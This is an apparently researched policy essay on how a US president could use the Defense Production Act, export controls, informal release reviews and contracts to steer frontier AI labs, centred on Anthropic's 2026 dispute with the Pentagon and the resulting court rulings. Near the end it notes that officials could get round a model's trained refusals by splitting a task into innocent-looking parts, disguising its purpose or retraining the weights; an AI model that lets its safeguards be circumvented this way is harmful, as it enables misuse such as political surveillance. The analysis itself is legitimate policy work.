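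The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task. In cyber security, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that its successor, GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven.

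A lag of a few months would considerably limit a president's advantage if he were dismantling checks on his power over a four-year term. Opposition parties, newspapers and state governments could use models nearly as good as his, and a Chinese or French developer could supply those models without the US government's permission. Since automated enforcement and surveillance don't require the best models, his main advantages would be government data and legal authority.

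The lag offers much less protection if a short lead is decisive, so control over the American labs is most useful to someone planning a sudden seizure of power. Suppose a new model can find and exploit weaknesses in military networks that no earlier model could. A small group with sole access to it might need only a few weeks to act, and an equivalent open model released four months later would be too late to help the defenders. The group could also extend its lead by using the model to speed up AI research. Epoch's comparison covers models with public scores, so a lab's unreleased systems could give insiders a lead of more than four months.

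Nobody has shown that a lead of this length would be decisive. A capable model still has to work in real institutions, and defenders using slightly older models could prepare. Open weights don't give everyone equal power, because a state government that downloads Kimi still needs chips to run it at scale.

### Could a lab move abroad?

Anthropic has had the clearest reason to consider leaving the US. It refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the defence secretary designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier threatens national security. London's mayor invited the company to move to the city (City AM, *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*), and British officials worked on proposals for a larger office and a second stock listing there (Engadget, *The UK government reportedly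 wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*). Anthropic then took London office space for 800 people, according to Shehadi (2026), *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. AI News put its existing British staff at about 200. The company's headquarters, however, remain in San Francisco.

If a lab wanted to leave the United States altogether, its model weights would be the easiest thing to move, since they are files it could copy to a foreign server. The government could make that illegal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most powerful closed weights, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Another president could bring back such a rule through the Commerce Department.

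Staff would be harder to move. No general law stops an American engineer from taking a job in London, but many would have families, homes or better offers in California. US export law can also restrict what Americans do abroad. In 2022 the Commerce Department barred them from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. Congress allowed these restrictions only for a few purposes, such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so applying one to ordinary AI research in Britain would be open to challenge.

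Chips are the largest obstacle. Epoch's figures suggest that about 18 per cent of AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China, or very roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million, so it would have needed a third of that capacity, much of which other customers were already using. Buying new chips would be slow and expensive. IFP, a US think tank, reports that some customers have offered double the usual price to secure supply in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage. Huawei is a poor alternative, since Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

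A lab could therefore build up a foreign branch over several years, which might strengthen the lab's position in negotiations. But the lab couldn't move abroad quickly in a crisis, because a president can tighten export rules much faster than anyone can build data centres. Even if it did move, it would still depend on chips that US rules cover, and it would be subject to the demands of its new host country.

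US law thus reaches most frontier AI, although its hold is weaker on Chinese and French developers and on models that anyone can download. This gives a president a way to influence AI developers, but it doesn't show that he will use it. Presidents have had Google and Microsoft within their jurisdiction for decades without taking control of either. The president also shares this power with Congress and the states, which can regulate a company in San Francisco, and the company can sue the government in federal court. Anthropic did so, and a judge temporarily blocked its designation.

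## Legal powers and contracts a president can use to steer AI companies

The second premise is that a president can compel AI companies to cooperate, or press them until they do. Four powers matter most.

| Power | Trigger | Who signs | What the government can order | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | A finding that an order serves national defence | Usually a contracting officer; the Commerce Department for most allocations | Priority for government orders, allocation of scarce supplies, information | Reject the order on listed grounds, appeal to the Commerce Department, sue |
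| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | The president, then the Treasury or Commerce Department | A ban or freeze on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Apply for a licence, sue |
| Export controls | A national security or foreign policy concern, with no need for an emergency | The Commerce Department | A licence requirement for sharing goods or technology with foreigners | Apply for a licence, appeal within the department, sue on limited grounds |
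| Federal purchasing | An agency's need, and money to pay for it | A contracting officer | Whatever the contract provides | Decline to sell, or protest the award |

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act had seven titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one that let the president requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining titles let a president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce supplies, finance production and demand information.

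To give an order priority, an agency attaches a rating to the contract. The supplier has to fill that order before unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order. It may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Wilful refusal without a valid reason is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. A company that complies is legally protected from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), that protection survives even if the rest of the Act lapses.

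Allocation is more drastic, because the government decides how much of a scarce good goes to each use. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Because AI chips are in short supply, a president might well make that finding about them. H.R. 7688, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would limit such control to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days.

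The power to demand information lets the president issue subpoenas, require reports and conduct inspections. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results. Critics objected that Congress meant the power for surveys of industrial capacity, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 before any court had decided whether they were right.

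"National defence" can be interpreted broadly. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that the Act's purposes include foreign policy objectives. On 22 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections and with fuel prices high, Trump determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defence, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. This made federal funding possible. The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These were subsidies, not compulsory orders, but they depended on the same kind of presidential finding.

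Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The extension was part of a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Lawmakers could use the deadline to narrow the Act, but if the renewal is inside a spending bill, doing so risks a government shutdown. During a lapse, agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts but could arguably place new orders under some existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

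### Could the DPA force a lab to retrain a model?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of its models. No court has ruled on whether the Act would have allowed this, and the answer depends on exactly what the government demands.

If the government only wants priority access to a model the lab already sells, the Act clearly applies. Its application is less clear if the government wants the same model without contract terms that forbid certain uses. The lab would argue that these are part of its regular terms of sale, which a buyer has to accept. The government would reply that the regulation covers matters such as price and payment, and doesn't let a supplier decide what the military does with a product.

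The government would have the most trouble defending a demand to retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. The lab could say that it doesn't make such a product, and that Congress wrote the Act to direct existing production, not to make companies invent things. It could also argue that its choices about what a model will say are protected speech, a question the courts haven't settled. But contractors often adapt products for the military, and the Act lets the president require any company to accept an order he finds it "capable" of filling. The Act is broader on this point than the regulation, which the Commerce Department could rewrite.

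Even if the government won, it would need the lab's engineers to retrain the model. The Act doesn't let a president impose employment contracts, so he couldn't use it to conscript the engineers, and they could resign. An administration that had the model weights could hire other people to do the retraining.

### The limit set by *Youngstown*

A president might consider seizing an AI company's model weights or data centre. Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. The DPA still had a title allowing requisition at the time, but the government had dismissed that procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

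Courts now usually apply the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who sent troops into a data centre on his own authority would probably fall into the weakest category, because Congress deliberately let the DPA's requisition power expire. He might instead cite the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Those orders must be for "articles or materials", and nobody knows whether a court would count access to an AI model.

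*Youngstown* is therefore a strong defence against a seizure when the president has no statute to cite, but a much weaker one when the president can claim that a vaguely worded statute already authorises it.

### Emergencies and export controls

To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. His officials can then freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, or forbid dealings in it. A president could use this to freeze a foreign fund's shares in a lab, but he would struggle to apply it to the lab's dealings with Americans. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, which shows that the Court will read limits into it.

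Export controls can be used without an emergency, and in 2026 they had a much greater effect on a lab inside the United States. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Export rules can cut off Americans' access because a service open to the public is also open to foreigners, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. On 26 June Anthropic said the department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, Stratfor reported.

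### An example: the newest model and most of the compute

If a president wanted priority access to a lab's newest model, and to 60 per cent of the compute it uses, for a secret project, his lawyers would probably choose the Defense Production Act (DPA), because courts are more likely to uphold an order that rests on a statute.

An official would find that the project serves national defence, and the Pentagon would then place a rated contract for access to the model. If the lab already sells access, it has few grounds for refusing. It has a better argument for refusing if the model is unreleased, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years.

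The compute might be easier to get. If the lab rents it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the Pentagon could place a second rated order with the cloud company. That company could hardly claim that it doesn't supply compute, and it would have to put the government's work ahead of the lab's. The lab could then lose most of its compute, and the cloud company's protection from liability would make it hard for the lab to recover damages.

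The president would also have to pay for the compute, and could lawfully do so only if Congress had appropriated money for the purpose. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, 60 per cent of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025 would cost about $12.5 billion a year.

The lab could ask the Commerce Department for an exception, appeal a refusal, and go to court, though judges usually defer to presidents on what national defence requires. The lab would have a strong case if it could show that the project was really for the president's re-election campaign, but secrecy might keep its lawyers from finding that out.

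Unless the president won the retraining argument or got the lab to agree, he would have at most the use of the model and a great deal of compute. He wouldn't have a copy of the weights or a version without refusals, because the lab could say it had never sold either.

### How a voluntary review came to resemble a licence

In 2026 Trump gained influence over new AI models without asking Congress for a new law. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with the government. Under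 Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

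The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said publicly that this shouldn't become the long-term norm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

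On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Both companies had previously chosen the members of their early-access programmes. The White House says that participation is voluntary and denies that it approves releases. CNBC's sources were anonymous, so OpenAI's statements are better evidence. They confirm that OpenAI held back a launch because the government asked, but not that it would have suffered for refusing.

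The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it while open-source developers had largely been left out, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops labs sharing models with foreign governments.

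Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He argues that no single step created it, but that companies now know what happened to Anthropic and treat requests accordingly. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and that this one could empower them as well as the White House. A large lab might gladly accept a short delay if the process kept smaller rivals out.

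The arrangement gives a company less legal protection than a formal licence would. A licensing law would normally include criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. But Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a lab that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police their own AI development. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology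 officer.

On 3 December the task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to computer systems. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and each will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

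These commitments leave monitoring to the companies and their auditors, and none lets the president block a release or choose a model's users. The membership of the task force overseeing the accord is more worrying, because it includes the head of an agency that can investigate the companies and a senior official of a department that buys from them. Since *Slaughter*, the president can fire the FTC's commissioners at will. A company might therefore hesitate to reject a suggestion from the task force even though the accord is voluntary.

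### Purchasing terms and equity stakes

Purchasing contracts set what the government's own AI may do, though a company can refuse to sell. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed officials, in its AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. A vendor that accepts this language gives up its own restrictions and relies on legal limits, which the executive's own lawyers will usually be the first to interpret. For example, agencies buy commercial data about Americans that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Using AI to build profiles of millions of people from that data could arguably be a lawful use.

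The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, proposed similar terms for civilian purchases in March 2026. Its draft clause would license agencies to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and bar those systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. In 2025, Trump had already signed an executive order against "woke AI" that directs agencies to buy language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. A company can refuse such terms, but Anthropic's supply-chain designation suggests that a company that does so may lose more than the contract.

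A president can also gain influence over companies through government shareholdings. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker, paid for largely with grants it had already awarded. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has little formal control. It has more control over US Steel, where it obtained a "golden share" as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in a frontier lab could let a president block a move abroad, but the lab would have to agree to it, perhaps in return for an approval it badly needed.

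An administration can also reward companies. Under a 2025 programme, the Commerce Department selects packages of American AI products for help with foreign sales. Its "national champions" plan, announced in February 2026, would bring leading companies from partner countries into those packages. A lab that the department left out would struggle to prove that it had a right to be included.

### The Nvidia episode

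In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier labs use. The Washington Post reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy had considered using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to press the board to take him back. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* cites one of the Post's three sources, who said that the Act doesn't let a president appoint a chief executive, but that officials could have used it to make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would have hurt its profits and share price. The Pentagon denied the account.

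Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and there is no sign that anyone invoked the Act. Trump had publicly called for his return and confirmed that he had phoned in to a board meeting to argue for it. Nobody outside the board can know how much this influenced the decision. But if the Post's report is right, officials were considering using a lawful kind of order for a purpose Congress never authorized, and the board might have given in before any judge had reviewed it.

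### Which powers are most open to abuse

A state needs some of these powers. De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, since governments have for decades reviewed other technologies with military uses. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. If a new model could break into hospital networks, Congress might take too long to pass a law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also argues that the classified benchmark is valuable, because any workable system of mandatory review would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

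The power to demand information seems the safest to keep. It can expose trade secrets, but it doesn't let a president stop a product or redirect a company's work. Priority orders are riskier, though they create a contract, cost money and give the company some grounds for refusing. Export controls are much easier to abuse, because the Commerce Department can restrict one company's model overnight and courts have little power to review its reasons. But abolishing them would be a mistake, because they are also the fastest way to stop a dangerous release. De Mooy suggests publishing the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as export rules long did with encryption. A company could then at least show when the government had treated a rival's similar model differently.

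Informal approval is the power most open to abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the White House alone decides whether a lab can earn revenue, it can extract concessions, including over what the lab's models output. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria.

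Preventing a dangerous release requires only the power to delay it. Choosing who gets the model first is a separate power, and Congress could give it to an independent body that picked hospitals and utilities by published criteria. The government would still get early access itself. Thirty days is a reasonable time to look for security flaws, but it could also give a president the few weeks of exclusive access that might matter in a sudden seizure of power. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model during that time, but officials who answer to the president would have to enforce them.

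## Whether AI companies can refuse the government

A president's powers over AI companies would matter less if the companies could refuse. Private companies hold the weights of nearly all frontier models and employ the people who know how to train the next ones. A president who wanted a model to profile his opponents would need a company's help. The company might refuse on principle, or because its staff would resign or its foreign customers would leave. On this view, private ownership is a check on the executive.

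How well refusal works depends on what a company refuses to do. It can decline a contract, which the law generally allows. It can sell its product but limit how it may be used, and sue if the buyer ignores the limits. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, so the limits don't depend on the buyer's honesty. Or it can defy a legal order, such as a warrant, and face fines or prosecution. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mostly about limits on use and limits built into the model, where the law is least settled.

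### From a $200 million contract to a ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

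That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

The Pentagon didn't want to depend on a supplier's permission. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

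On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential to the military. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

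At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael was still negotiating, and told Amodei by email on 4 March that they were "very close".

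### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
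| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the San Francisco case, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. His formal designation depended on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it had no such access, and the government dropped the claim. The remaining justification was a lack of trust, which he blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the administration had wanted to make a public example of the company, in violation of the First Amendment. She also ruled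 that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out his reasoning. He held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without any bad motive. Because Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system would fail when needed. Katsas said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026), but held that they were irrelevant. He also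 accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. On due process, he ruled that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic's objections after the designation.

Some of the evidence for this was weak. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) adds that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training and future updates because the government had abandoned its claim about models already in use. Still, a military planner might worry about a model that its developer has trained to refuse some tasks, even without proof of past sabotage.

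Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" before "otherwise manipulate", so she thought it covered only manipulation that was similarly hostile or deceptive. In her view, Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally treated as a national security threat. National Law Review similarly argues that an ordinary business software supplier might now qualify as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading the law could apply to all of them.

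The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, but not the dispute over speech. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin thought the government had failed to show, as it had to, that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. She was also judging a wider set of actions, including the social media posts by Trump and Hegseth. The contract dispute is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using it for unrelated work.

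Both rulings remained in force in November. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the rest of the government may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. On 18 November the administration urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

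### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Accountability is a much better argument for the government's side than the attacks on Anthropic's politics that Trump and Hegseth mostly relied on. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can question the defence secretary under oath, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the think tank's brief in the D.C. case, the only one from an outside group to support the government. The brief argues that accountable officials must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

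A missile defence system might use a model that its developer has trained to wait for human approval. If a hundred missiles arrived at once, people could die because the model waited, and the commander might discover the problem only during the attack. Even if the developer is right that the model makes too many mistakes to act alone, weighing that risk against the risk of delay is a military judgement. Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must make it.

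This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work, or show that a usage limit is a veto over military operations. The military can use another company's model for the prohibited task, so a limit would come close to a veto only if no other model were good enough.

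The argument also depends on "lawful" being an adequate limit. This is doubtful for surveillance, because the law has gaps and the executive interprets it first. Congress could close those gaps by prohibiting the uses that Anthropic objected to, so that elected officials would make the decision rather than a company.

### What rivals agreed to

A refusal does little to restrain the government if another company will sell it a similar model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The Pentagon had made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, like Anthropic's. The leading labs' models are also close in capability.

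OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published largely tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. It also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater".

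xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful uses a few days earlier. In April, Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract is said to state that nobody should use the AI for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If these reports are accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept language about Anthropic's two concerns, but wanted the final say over what it meant.

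A company that refuses alone therefore loses more than the government does. Its revenue goes to a rival, while the government only has to switch to the rival's model and accept any loss in quality.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic forecast to the San Francisco court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Judge Lin blocked the measures within a month.

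The dispute did not deter investors for long. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television the next day that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could withstand the dispute because it had so many other customers. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military might have had to give in.

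There is no public estimate of the cost to the government. The Pentagon's technology office gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and trade groups told the court that contractors had to redesign what they sold. Officials still wanted the technology. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Trump had said that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but less than two months later, in April, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using Mythos, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it.

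### Four earlier refusals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA asked American phone companies for customers' call records without a court order. Qwest refused because its lawyers doubted that this was legal, but other large carriers reportedly cooperated. The NSA still built a database of records covering most of the country's calls, and the public did not learn of Qwest's refusal until 2006. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had punished the company by withholding contracts. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. A jury convicted him, and no court has accepted the claim.

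In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to hand over certain users' communications without individual warrants, under a new surveillance law. Yahoo challenged the order before the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and lost. The government then asked for fines of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo complied in May 2008 and lost its appeal that August. The courts kept its identity secret until 2013, so it couldn't ask its customers for support.

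In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple fought the order publicly and asked the court to withdraw it, with support from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Another judge, in New York, rejected a similar government request in a drug case. The FBI dropped the San Bernardino case in March after an outside firm unlocked the phone for it. Apple never had to write the software, and no higher court decided who was right.

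Employees pushed Google to stop working on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the work, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

### When refusal works

None of these companies stopped the government from pursuing its aim by other means, but Apple and Google avoided doing the work themselves. Apple achieved the most. It had a plausible legal argument, it could explain its case to the public, and its competitors supported it. The FBI also wanted something that didn't exist and that Apple's engineers would have had to make. An order to retrain a model would be similar.

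Publicity helped Apple, but Yahoo couldn't use it. It both helped and hurt Anthropic. More than a dozen groups, including former judges, retired military officers and trade associations, filed briefs on Anthropic's side in the D.C. case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Michael's memo used the company's public statements as a reason to designate it, and Hegseth's order, though it had no legal basis, frightened customers for almost a month until Lin intervened.

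Even a strong legal case gives a company only limited protection. Lin found the administration's conduct unlawful on several grounds, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude because it had also relied on a second law, which was contested in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

Staff pressure works best when the company is free to decline. It was enough to end a contract at Google, but an employee petition wouldn't have excused Yahoo from obeying the surveillance court. Mass resignations might be more effective at a frontier lab than at a phone company, because few people can train the best models. Resignations would hurt a government that wanted new models much more than one that only needed to use existing models.

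A united refusal by the companies would do the most to solve the substitution problem, but they didn't unite in 2026. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, while both companies made their own deals with the Pentagon. An open agreement among labs to refuse certain work might also expose them to antitrust claims. Legislation would be more dependable, since a rival can't win a contract by offering to do something that Congress has prohibited.

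### Once the government has a copy

It is harder for a company to keep refusing the government after it has delivered its model. According to evidence before the San Francisco court, Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what officials ask it. The company said its limits on military use were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic would have to find out that officials were using Claude to sort Americans' messages by political opinion, for example, before it could sue for breach of contract.

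A model's training may still lead it to refuse. Officials could try to avoid a refusal by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts or disguising its purpose. Retraining the model would be more thorough, but officials would need usable weights. They may not have them even if the model runs on a government network, because the developer or cloud company can restrict access to the files. Retraining without permission would probably also breach the contract, but again the company would have to discover it.

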